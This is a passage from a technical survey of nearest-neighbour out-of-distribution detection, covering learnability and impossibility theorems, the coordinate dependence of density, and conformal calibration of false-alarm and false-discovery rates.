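The convergence results assume that the reference vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution as the vectors of new ID inputs. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues and Bahri and colleagues both use the encoder's training data as the reference set. The encoder's weights depend on all of those images, so the stored vectors are not independent of one another. Training also tends to pull these vectors together, which makes them unrepresentative of the vectors the detector will receive.

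Building the reference set from ID images that the encoder was not trained on would solve this. The encoder is a fixed function once training has finished, so new images produce independent representations if the images themselves are independent. However, those images could otherwise have been used to improve the classifier, and they may not be independent. For example, consecutive frames from one car journey are nearly identical, so 50,000 of them carry much less information than 50,000 frames from separate journeys.

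The theorems also assume that the distance metric and k are chosen in advance. If someone compares several settings on OOD examples and keeps the best one, a guarantee for a single setting does not automatically apply to the one selected.

Changing the metric can have different effects in a finite sample and in the limit. If the data have a density in the full space, whitening, the linear transformation behind Mahalanobis distance, multiplies that density by the same constant everywhere and so preserves the density ranking. With enough data, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis neighbour scores would then order any two points of different positive density in the same way, but with 50,000 vectors in hundreds of dimensions they may disagree often. In two cases that matter for novelty detection, they can disagree however much data there is. For data on a curved surface of low dimension, whitening stretches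 some parts of the surface more than others, which changes the relative densities. For inputs outside the familiar region, which have zero density, the neighbour score approaches the distance to the nearest familiar data as the reference set grows (with k/n shrinking to zero), and that distance depends on the metric.

Normalization changes the density that the score estimates. The density on the sphere combines familiar inputs with feature vectors of every length. An OOD input whose feature vector has an unusual length but a common direction therefore has low density before normalization and high density after it. Density theorems apply equally to both versions and give no reason to prefer one.

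## Theorems on when novelty detection is impossible

The density guarantees assume that OOD inputs fall where familiar data are rare. Without some assumption about where OOD inputs fall, no detector can be reliable, whether or not it uses neighbour distances. Several theorems state this precisely, and some also give conditions under which detection is possible. Neighbour scores are well suited to one of these conditions, a gap between familiar and novel data.

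### Learning from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat OOD detection as a learning problem, extending work they published in 2022. The learner receives n inputs from an ID distribution and none from the OOD distribution, and returns a rule that accepts or flags new inputs. A share α of the test inputs is OOD. With a single familiar class, the rule's risk is its overall error rate:

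risk = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs flagged) + α × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

A domain is an ID distribution paired with an OOD distribution. An algorithm can be designed for a known set of possible domains, but not for the particular one it will face. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's average risk approaches that of the best available rule as n grows, at a rate that holds for every possible domain. Ordinary supervised learning can succeed for all distributions at once because the training and test data come from the same distribution. In OOD detection, the training data contain no information about the OOD distribution, so any guarantee has to restrict the possible domains.

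Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is one obstacle. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, OOD inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and a proportion α of test inputs are OOD. The two densities are equal between 0.5 and 1, so the best rule accepts inputs in that range if α is below one half and flags them if α is above one half. ID data contain no information about α, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule is best.

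Fang and colleagues use this problem to derive a necessary condition for learning OOD detection. The lowest possible risk must equal the weighted sum of the lowest possible false alarm rate and the lowest possible share of missed OOD inputs. Accepting everything makes the false alarm rate zero, and flagging everything makes the misses zero, so both minimums and their weighted sum are zero. But the lowest possible risk in the example with α = 1/2 is 0.25, so the condition fails. Therefore, no algorithm can learn OOD detection if every domain is possible, except in the trivial case where all the available rules make the same decisions. They also prove a similar result for AUROC.

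Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that an ordinary neural network can learn to detect OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues show that a fully connected network of fixed size can learn to detect every OOD distribution with a separate support (roughly, the region where its inputs can occur) only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, some large enough network can do so.

Digital images technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 images. But a learner can succeed in a finite space by memorizing its training inputs and accepting only exact copies of them. It then never accepts an OOD input, and false alarms become rare once it has seen nearly every familiar input that is likely to occur. No training set could come close to containing nearly every likely photograph.

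Fang and colleagues also find more useful conditions for learnability. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions on a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when each has a single rule that is nearly optimal against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if the mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between two positive constants on a region of finite size, a perfect rule exists, and the set of rules is not too flexible. The upper limit on density prevents OOD inputs from being concentrated in a tiny gap between ID inputs.

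In the last favourable case, the ID and OOD supports are more than some distance τ apart. Fang and colleagues state that if the space is also closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible value. They leave open whether a comparable theory is possible for OOD data that closely resemble ID data.

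### What a gap between the supports makes possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two forms of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size achieves the desired accuracy and confidence in every domain, so an engineer can fix the size of the reference set in advance. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops and achieves the same accuracy, but the number of inputs it needs may depend on the unknown ID distribution.

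They prove that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. After a finite number of training inputs, the learner cannot tell this distribution from one with a very narrow gap somewhere in the interval, and every OOD input might be at a single point y inside that gap. To keep its risk at or below λ in all such domains, the learner must accept any given y with probability at most λ/α. Averaged over the interval, it then accepts at most a share λ/α of familiar inputs when there is no gap. This gives

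λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which rearranges to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

Therefore, if half of the test inputs are OOD, the risk in the worst domain is at least 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing, however much familiar data the learner sees. The argument also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a perfect rule is learnable whenever the set of rules is simple enough for supervised learning.

To get positive results, Garov and Chaudhuri introduce the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. Given training inputs S, it accepts the set

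B(S) = all points outside the OOD support in every possible domain that could have produced S

and flags everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, provided that the true domain is among those considered, so its only errors are false alarms. If disjoint supports are the only assumption, B(S) contains just the training inputs themselves. If the supports are more than τ apart, every point within τ of a training input is also safe to accept. The procedure then becomes a neighbour rule with k = 1, which accepts an input when r₁ is at most τ.

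The table lists their results. A Hölder density changes by at most C·r^γ over a distance r, for known constants C and γ.

| Assumption about the domains | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support is bounded |
| Disjoint supports, with a Hölder ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID support is bounded |
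| Disjoint supports, with a convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, with a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | No, even if the ID support is bounded |

A no-free-lunch theorem shows why a gap alone does not give uniform learnability. Suppose that any 2N of 3N points could be the familiar ones and the other N are OOD. After N training inputs, at least N familiar points and all N OOD points are still unseen, and the learner cannot tell them apart. Accepting all the unseen points gives a risk of α, and flagging them all gives a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. In the worst domain, the learner's risk is at least the smaller of the two. On an infinite line, any number of points can be spaced 2τ apart, so no fixed sample size is enough. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points at that spacing.

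For an ID support of diameter at most R in m dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the region that might contain it into M small cubes with diagonals of length τ, where M is less than (2√m·R/τ)^m. One training input in a cube is enough for the rule to accept the whole cube. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of

N = (M/ε)·ln(M/δ)

inputs reaches every cube that holds at least ε/M of the ID probability. The missed cubes together hold at most ε, which limits the false alarm rate. The printed formula has ε in place of δ, so it gives a confidence of 1 − ε.

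A smoothness assumption can replace the assumption of a gap between the ID and OOD supports, because a smooth density is low near the other distribution's support. If the OOD density is smooth, small balls around the training inputs contain few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth, few training inputs fall near the OOD support, and Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts only cubes that contain enough training inputs. A nearest-neighbour rule with a larger k similarly requires several training inputs nearby.

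When the ID support is convex, the procedure can accept everything in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. This works poorly if most of the data lie on the edge of the support. It is useless for normalized representations, which lie on a sphere, because the convex hull of points on a sphere touches the sphere only at those points.

### How many reference vectors the margin requires

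Normalized representations meet the boundedness condition because no two points on a sphere of radius 1 are more than 2 apart. The unproved premise is the margin, which requires every OOD vector to lie more than τ from every possible familiar vector after encoding. An encoder violates this premise if it maps novel and familiar inputs to the same point.

If the margin holds, the neighbour rule accepts no OOD inputs for any k. Since r_k is never smaller than r₁, an input with r_k at or below τ has at least one reference vector within τ. The same is true when the average distance to k neighbours is at or below τ. Raising k at a fixed threshold therefore cannot cause a missed detection, though it can cause false alarms. This argument requires every vector in the reference set to come from a familiar input.

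False alarms are rare only if nearly every familiar representation lies within τ of a reference vector. If the familiar representations fill the whole sphere, each ball of radius τ covers roughly τ^(m−1) of it, so covering the sphere takes roughly (1/τ)^(m−1) reference vectors. For τ = 0.5 and m = 512, that is 2^511, or about 10^154. This is an underestimate, since using the exact area inside each ball gives more than 10^162. If the representations lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension 10, the rough estimate falls to 2^10, or about 1,000.

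These figures assume ideally placed vectors, and random ones leave gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri's argument requires cells no more than 0.5 across, and a ten-dimensional surface has roughly 4^10, or about one million, of them. By their formula, keeping the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence then takes about 350 million reference vectors. If only the average false alarm rate over possible reference sets must stay below 5%, about 7.7 million are enough, because that average is at most M/(2.718·N) for M cells and N reference vectors. Both numbers are worst cases, but even the smaller one is six times the size of the ImageNet training set.

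No detector can avoid the exponential growth in high dimensions. If it takes N balls of radius τ to cover a sphere, the sphere has room for at least N points that are more than τ apart. By the no-free-lunch argument, no detector can then guarantee a low risk in every domain with margin τ unless its reference set has more than about N/3 vectors. For τ = 0.5 and m = 512, N/3 is still more than 10^162.

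An engineer can measure the false alarm rate on a calibration set without relying on these bounds. If a threshold of 0.5 accepts 95% of calibration inputs, the reference set covers familiar data well enough at that distance. A margin above 0.5 would rule out missed detections, but the engineer cannot tell from ID data whether such a margin exists.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

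The impossibility results so far concern learners that have only a sample of familiar data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even exact knowledge of the ID density does not determine which inputs are novel. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates from x to z = f(x), the density changes according to

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

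where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume near x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

Suppose 90% of familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 10% evenly between 0.5 and 1. The densities are 1.8 and 0.2. If we stretch the first half to 18 times its length and leave the second half unchanged, the densities become 0.1 and 0.2. The stretch loses no information, but a density rule now ranks inputs in the first half as the most novel, instead of those in the second.

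Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with almost any ranking. For an ID density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change to a single coordinate can turn the density into any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Fixing the final distribution in advance does not prevent the problem. For any two points in two or more dimensions, they construct a map that swaps the points' densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. An encoder whose representations are exactly Gaussian could therefore place a given novel input near the centre or far in the tail. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a similar failure, in which a transformation moves the background data close to the signal, so a search for low background density misses the signal.

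One of Le Lan and Dinh's examples is a picture of 125 × 125 pixels. Most are nearly black, a few are white, and fewer still are a particular dark grey. To a person the white pixels stand out, but they occupy such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones, about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a density rule flags them instead. (The equality requires about 1 in 1,001 pixels to be white; the share printed in the paper, 1001⁻³, is far too small.)

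A nearest-neighbour score can avoid this error if k is large enough. The picture contains about 16 white pixels, so when k is well below 16, a white pixel's k-th neighbour is another white pixel close by. Once k exceeds 16, that neighbour is a dark pixel more than 400 units away, and the white pixels get the highest novelty scores. With a fixed k/n, the score also reflects how isolated a small cluster is. Exact density estimation requires k/n to shrink to zero, which would remove this advantage.

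Le Lan and Dinh rely on the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates should not alter which inputs count as anomalous. A defender of neighbour scores could reject this principle on the grounds that engineers choose an encoder precisely because distances in its coordinates are meaningful. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can be a useful starting assumption, but they argue that judging whether it suits density methods requires prior knowledge, for example about how anomalies are distributed. On this view, an engineer who chooses an encoder is already assuming something about what OOD inputs look like, and should state that assumption.

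One way to state the claim is as a ratio of the ID density to an explicit background density for anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh note that this ratio does not change under a change of coordinates, because both densities are multiplied by the same factor. However, the background density is hard to choose. Sun and colleagues, for example, model OOD data as uniform, but data that are uniform in one encoder's coordinates will generally not be uniform in another's.

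### Why the OOD data need a definition

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any score that reduces an input to a single number, some other data distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. The detection rate then equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is 0.5. For example, suppose the ID data follow a symmetric two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Reflecting every point from two opposite quadrants into the other two leaves half the plane empty, but each point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density under the original Gaussian. A density score cannot distinguish the new distribution from the original.

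The same construction works for neighbour scores. Keeping only some of the familiar inputs that have equal scores changes the input distribution without changing the scores. These counterexamples place OOD inputs among familiar ones. Benchmarks usually exclude such cases, as the OpenOOD v1.5 definition does.

When the supports overlap, a worse density model can give better detection. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a generative image model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true ID distribution. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first, stopping while it was still a poor match. When the novel images were photographs of celebrities, the true density gave an AUROC of 0.96 and the poor estimate gave 0.98.

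Disjoint ID and OOD supports would answer part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection. An invertible change of coordinates cannot move an input from outside the ID support to inside it, so a perfect density model would still assign OOD inputs zero density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider disjoint supports a reasonable assumption for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although they call it untestable. They think generative models assign higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images because of estimation error.

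In one of their calculations, the ID data are spread evenly over a million possible inputs and the OOD data over 10,000 others. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the OOD inputs ranks every OOD input as more familiar than any ID input. Its average log-likelihood on ID data falls by only 0.01, so a test on ID data might not reveal the problem.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that supports are completely disjoint, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make them overlap. Even if the supports are disjoint, the width of the gap between them depends on the coordinates. An invertible map can shrink a gap from 1 to 0.001 while keeping the supports disjoint, but neighbour scores would then need far more reference vectors to make use of the gap.

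### Checking whether real data meet the conditions

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the theorems are about the worst domain while experiments involve more typical ones. Fang and colleagues likewise regard images with clearly different content and style as a learnable case. However, an encoder may not preserve a clear difference between images. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, yet with Bahri and colleagues' encoder the neighbour score did worse than chance at telling them apart.

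An engineer with a sample of OOD inputs can partly test the margin by setting the threshold on ID calibration data and counting how many OOD inputs score below it. Even one such input shows that the margin is no larger than the threshold. If none of 10,000 independent OOD inputs scores below the threshold, the true share of OOD inputs that would do so is under 0.03% with 95% confidence. Detection can be useful without a perfect margin, because the share of missed inputs cannot exceed the share of OOD inputs within the threshold distance of familiar data. These numbers apply only to the source of the OOD sample.

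It would also help to measure how quickly the nearest-neighbour distances of new ID inputs shrink as the reference set grows. If the intrinsic dimension is b, doubling the number of reference vectors divides the typical distance by about 2^(1/b), a reduction of about 7% for b = 10 and 0.14% for b = 511. An engineer can estimate b by scoring calibration inputs against progressively larger parts of the reference set, then judge whether collecting more familiar data would lower the threshold enough to matter.

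Another test is whether the representations contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD representations from four ImageNet networks, then tested it on held-out examples. Even after training on OOD examples, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID data. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those representations. This claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate groups that a linear one cannot. Even if a classifier did separate the groups, that would not establish a margin, since they might differ only in a direction that contributes little to the distance.

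They also found that the most useful directions depend on the OOD data. For one network, they kept only 32 directions, computed from ImageNet and a set of images from unfamiliar classes. This improved a Mahalanobis detector on those unfamiliar classes but worsened it on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. So an engineer who finds a wide margin for one kind of OOD input still has to test the other kinds the system might receive.

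## Guarantees on false alarms from conformal calibration

No detector is guaranteed to catch OOD inputs without assumptions about where they fall. The false alarm rate is easier to control because it depends only on familiar data, of which the engineer has a sample. Conformal calibration uses such a sample to set the threshold for any novelty score. Its guarantee holds without assumptions about density, dimension or the quality of the encoder.

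### The conformal p-value

Suppose the calibration set contains n ID inputs that played no part in training the encoder or building the reference set. The engineer computes the neighbour score of each one, and then the score s of a new input. The conformal p-value of the new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as s, then p = 20/1,000 = 0.02. A small p-value means few familiar inputs look as novel as this one. The engineer picks a tolerable false alarm rate α and flags the input when p ≤ α.

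The guarantee assumes only that the calibration inputs and a new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable.

The encoder, the reference set, the metric and k are fixed before calibration, so exchangeable inputs produce exchangeable scores. Let s be the new ID input's score, and let ℓ be α(n + 1) rounded down. The n calibration scores and s form a pool of n + 1 scores. The rule flags the new input exactly when at most ℓ scores in the pool, including s itself, are at least as large as s. At most ℓ of the pooled scores can meet that condition, since any that do are among the ℓ largest. The new input is equally likely to hold any place in the pool, so the probability of a false alarm is at most ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is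 exactly ℓ/(n + 1).

The simple threshold from the first section, the 950th-lowest of 1,000 calibration scores, narrowly misses this standard. On average, it flags 51/1,001 of ID inputs, or 5.09%. The conformal rule uses the 951st-lowest score and flags 4.995% on average.

The proof holds for any fixed metric and k, so it gives no reason to prefer one setting to another. Euclidean distance with k = 1 and Mahalanobis distance with k = 500 get the same guarantee. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number also gets it, and would flag 5% of both ID and OOD inputs. Calibration would also have given Bahri and colleagues a valid 5% false alarm rate with the encoder that led to lower novelty scores for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images.

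A standard rank test can also attach a significance level to neighbour distances. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) applies the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares two samples, to distances between representations. The textbook version of this test assumes independent observations, but distances measured from the same input are not independent. An engineer who wants a guaranteed false alarm rate could treat the test's output as another score and calibrate it conformally.

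### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A deployed system uses only one of them, and its false alarm rate may be higher or lower than 5%.

If no scores tie, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution exactly. The rule flags inputs that score above the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so the false alarm rate is the share of all ID inputs above that score. For a random ID input, the share of ID inputs that score higher is uniform between 0 and 1. The false alarm rate is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 8% give a rate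 above 6%.

With n calibration inputs and a nominal false alarm rate of α, the relative spread of the actual rate shrinks roughly like 1/√(nα), so lower false alarm rates need more calibration data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) reports that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, the actual rate can easily exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

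To protect against an unlucky calibration set, the engineer can flag fewer inputs. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, look for a p-value cut-off a, stricter than α, that keeps the actual false alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. They find it by bisection:

1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 for a.
2. Try the midpoint, and let ℓ be a(n + 1) rounded down.
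3. Compute the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), the false alarm rate that only a share δ of calibration sets would exceed.
4. If this quantile is above α, make the midpoint the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
5. Repeat until the two limits correspond to neighbouring values of ℓ, and use the lower one.

For n = 999, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the search rejects 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 and accepts 0.031. After four more steps it ends at ℓ = 41, so the engineer flags inputs with p ≤ 0.041. The table gives the cut-offs for three sizes of calibration set.

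| Calibration inputs | p-value cut-off without protection | Cut-off for at most 5% false alarms with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 4.1% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 4.72% |

Each cut-off is also the average false alarm rate, so a small calibration set costs detection power.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a binomial condition that leads to the same answer. The false alarm rate exceeds α only if fewer than ℓ calibration inputs fall among the fraction α of all ID inputs with the highest novelty scores. This count follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability α, so the engineer needs the largest ℓ for which the probability of a count below ℓ is at most δ.

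These calculations cover a single α chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues give a stricter adjustment that covers all cut-offs at once, so the engineer can choose α after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value from about 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

### What breaks the guarantee

**Calibrating on the reference set.** Stored vectors tend to score lower than new ID inputs, so a threshold set on them is too low. With k = 1 and self-matches included, the system flags practically everything. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes cross-validation and bootstrap schemes that reuse scarce ID data for both fitting and calibration. The guarantees of these schemes vary by method and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee.

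If the encoder was trained on other data, an engineer can calibrate exactly with the reference set by adding the new input to the n reference vectors and scoring each of the n + 1 vectors against the other n. This treats all the vectors alike, so the proof applies again, but the reference scores may change with each new input.

Choosing k or the metric on the calibration data can raise the false alarm rate. Suppose an engineer calibrates 20 settings on the same 999 inputs and keeps the one that flags the most OOD examples. This favours settings whose thresholds are low by chance, and a low threshold also raises false alarms. If the 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen one could have an average false alarm rate of about 6.3%. The effect would be smaller for a sweep over k alone, because neighbouring values of k give similar scores.

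The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on separate data and calibrate afterwards. Tuning k on OOD images, as Yang and colleagues did for *OODD*, does not affect the false alarm guarantee as long as the calibration inputs are not used to make the choice. If there is too little data for this, the engineer can divide δ by the number of settings. For 20 settings and 999 calibration inputs, this lowers the cut-off from 4.1% to 3.3%, and with 90% confidence every setting then has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

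The false alarm rate can rise above its calibrated level when the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose 1% of calibration images were taken at night, and a threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 5% flags 4.75% of day images and 30% of night images. If night images make up 20% of the images the system receives in winter, the false alarm rate rises to 9.8%.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, examine a known correction that weights each calibration input by how much more common its kind is in deployment than in calibration. In the example, night images get a weight of 20 and day images about 0.8. The weighted p-value is

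p = (w + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least s) / (w + total weight of all calibration inputs)

where w is the new input's own weight. This restores the average guarantee if the weights are correct, but ten night images now carry a fifth of the total weight. By a common formula for effective sample size, the 999 inputs are worth about 215. The smallest p-value a night image can get is about 0.02, so a system with α = 0.01 could never flag one. If the calibration set contains no night images at all, reweighting cannot help.

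**Dependent inputs.** Hennhöfer and colleagues note that exchangeability often fails for temporal or spatial data. As an extreme example, the calibration set might hold 111 frames from each of nine car journeys, with every frame in a journey getting the same score. A tenth journey has a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher than the other nine. When it does, all its frames get a p-value of 1/1,000. The false alarm rate is therefore 10%, whether α is 5% or 0.1%. In effect there are only nine calibration inputs, which are too few for either level.

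**Anomalies in the calibration set.** These usually have the opposite effect. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider n₀ genuine ID inputs mixed with n₁ anomalies, and prove that the false alarm rate is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)]·(1 − α − G)

where G is the average share of the anomalies that score at or below the threshold. With 950 genuine inputs, 49 anomalies and α = 0.05, the rate falls to about 0.1% if every anomaly scores above the threshold. The system then misses any OOD input that does not look more novel than all 950 genuine ones. If every anomaly scores below the threshold, as could happen with an encoder that maps them to dense regions, the bound rises to only 5.3%.

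Deleting the most novel-looking calibration inputs can do more damage. If all 999 inputs are genuine, removing the top 49 as suspected anomalies raises the false alarm rate at α = 0.05 to 9.6%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring inputs and remove only the confirmed anomalies. In their experiments, this improved detection while still controlling false alarms.

Anomalies in the reference set, unlike those in the calibration set, do not affect the guarantee, because the proof treats the reference set as fixed. They can still make similar anomalies harder to detect.

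### Testing many inputs at once

At α = 0.05, a thousand familiar inputs produce about 50 false alarms, which can outnumber the correct alarms when novel inputs are rare. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, where the share is zero if the system flags nothing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control the false discovery rate. For a batch of M inputs and a target rate α, it sorts the p-values and finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most αj/M. It then flags the j inputs with the smallest p-values. For example, with ten inputs and a target of 10%, the first three limits are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.011 and 0.027 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three inputs.

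The original proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a way that keeps the procedure valid, and that the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of ID inputs in the batch. Like the basic guarantee, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

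Other methods do fail, including Fisher's combination test. This test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomalies, for example whether a camera has started to produce unfamiliar images. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%.

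They also tested Benjamini–Hochberg, with a correction for the estimated share of ID inputs, on seven datasets using an isolation forest, a tree-based detector. The target false discovery rate was 20%. On credit-card fraud the average rate was 19.1%, but a tenth of the simulated users had rates above 22.8%. Adjusting the p-values to protect individual users lowered the detection rate from 68% to 61% on credit-card fraud and from 42% to 10% on handwritten digits.

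In *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022), Marandon, Lei and colleagues extend the result to scores learned partly from the test batch. They train a classifier to distinguish one set of familiar inputs from a mixture of the calibration set and the unlabelled test batch. Novel inputs occur only in the mixture, so they tend to get high scores. The guarantee still holds because reordering the calibration and test inputs within the mixture doesn't change the training result. For the same reason, an engineer could estimate the covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance from the pooled calibration and test vectors without invalidating the p-values.

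*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) relaxes exchangeability further so that the test can use information about time, place or group. Each test input is paired with a separate familiar input, and both get the same weight, which is larger where anomalies seem more common. If the test input is ID, either member of the pair is equally likely to look more novel. The number of pairs in which the familiar member looks strongly novel therefore estimates the number of false discoveries. The method can also choose between several score models, provided that swapping the members of a pair would not change the choice. It could in principle choose k or the metric in this way, but it requires one extra familiar input for each test input.

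### Valid tests that detect almost nothing

Validity does not imply a useful detection rate, because a test that never flags anything raises no false alarms. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that a valid test can detect few anomalies even when its score has a high AUROC. They simulated two scores, each with an AUROC of 0.9. At a false alarm rate of u, the first detects a share 1 − (1 − u)⁹ of anomalies and the second a share u^(1/9).

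| False alarm rate | Detection rate, first score | Detection rate, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46% |

The test used 1,000 calibration inputs, batches of 1,000 inputs with 5% anomalies, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. Benjamini–Hochberg detected 0.02% of anomalies with the first score and 49.5% with the second. In large batches, the procedure needs a cut-off that an anomaly is about 181 times as likely as an ID input to pass, but with the first score this ratio never exceeds nine. Choosing k by AUROC alone could therefore give a setting that detects almost no anomalies at the required false alarm rate.

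The size of the calibration set limits detection even if the score separates anomalies from normal inputs perfectly, because with n calibration inputs no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration inputs, batches of 1,000 and a target false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg flags either at least ten inputs or none. If a batch contains only five anomalies, the average detection rate cannot exceed 3.1%, whatever the encoder, metric or k. With ten anomalies and perfect separation, the detection rate is 100%. For batches with five anomalies, 1,999 calibration inputs would remove the limit.

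The detection rate also depends on the random draw of the calibration set. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.99 and 2% anomalies, the average detection rate was 43%, but it was below 10% for a tenth of calibration sets and above 70% for another tenth. Protecting against unlucky sets can greatly reduce detection. In another simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg detected 56% of anomalies on average, and its false discovery rate exceeded the target for 31% of calibration sets. One of the adjustments from Bates and colleagues, set to 90% confidence, cut detection to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the detection rate was 61% without the adjustment and 48% with it.

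### Comparing settings at equal false alarm rates

A fair comparison of metrics or values of k should hold the encoder and the false alarm rate fixed and measure detection. Reehorst and Schniter fix the false alarm rate at 5%, but their detectors differ in more than the distance. They include a Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary classifier and CSI, an existing method that combines cosine similarity to the nearest training image with the length of the test image's vector and the output of a rotation classifier.

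| ID data | OOD data | Detection rate, CSI | Detection rate, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.6% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.3% | 21.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 61.9% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 76.5% | 76.3% |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 other classes. The encoders also differ, so the gaps cannot be attributed to the distance metric, but they show how much detection can vary at the same false alarm rate. Methods can also rank differently by AUROC than by detection rate. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a new way of combining scores raised AUROC from 0.919 to 0.921 but lowered detection from 59.8% to 57.6%.

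Reehorst and Schniter set these thresholds on the ID test images, not on a separate calibration set. The threshold for FPR95 is usually set the same way, so published sweeps that report it compare settings at equal measured false alarm rates but leave out the calibration error that a deployed system would have. With 999 calibration inputs, the 0.7-point standard deviation in the false alarm rate corresponds to about 1 point of detection rate for the second simulated score above and 4 points for the first. A gap of that size between two values of k could be due to chance if they were calibrated on different inputs. Calibrating both on the same inputs would cancel part of the error.

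## Experiments that vary the number of neighbours

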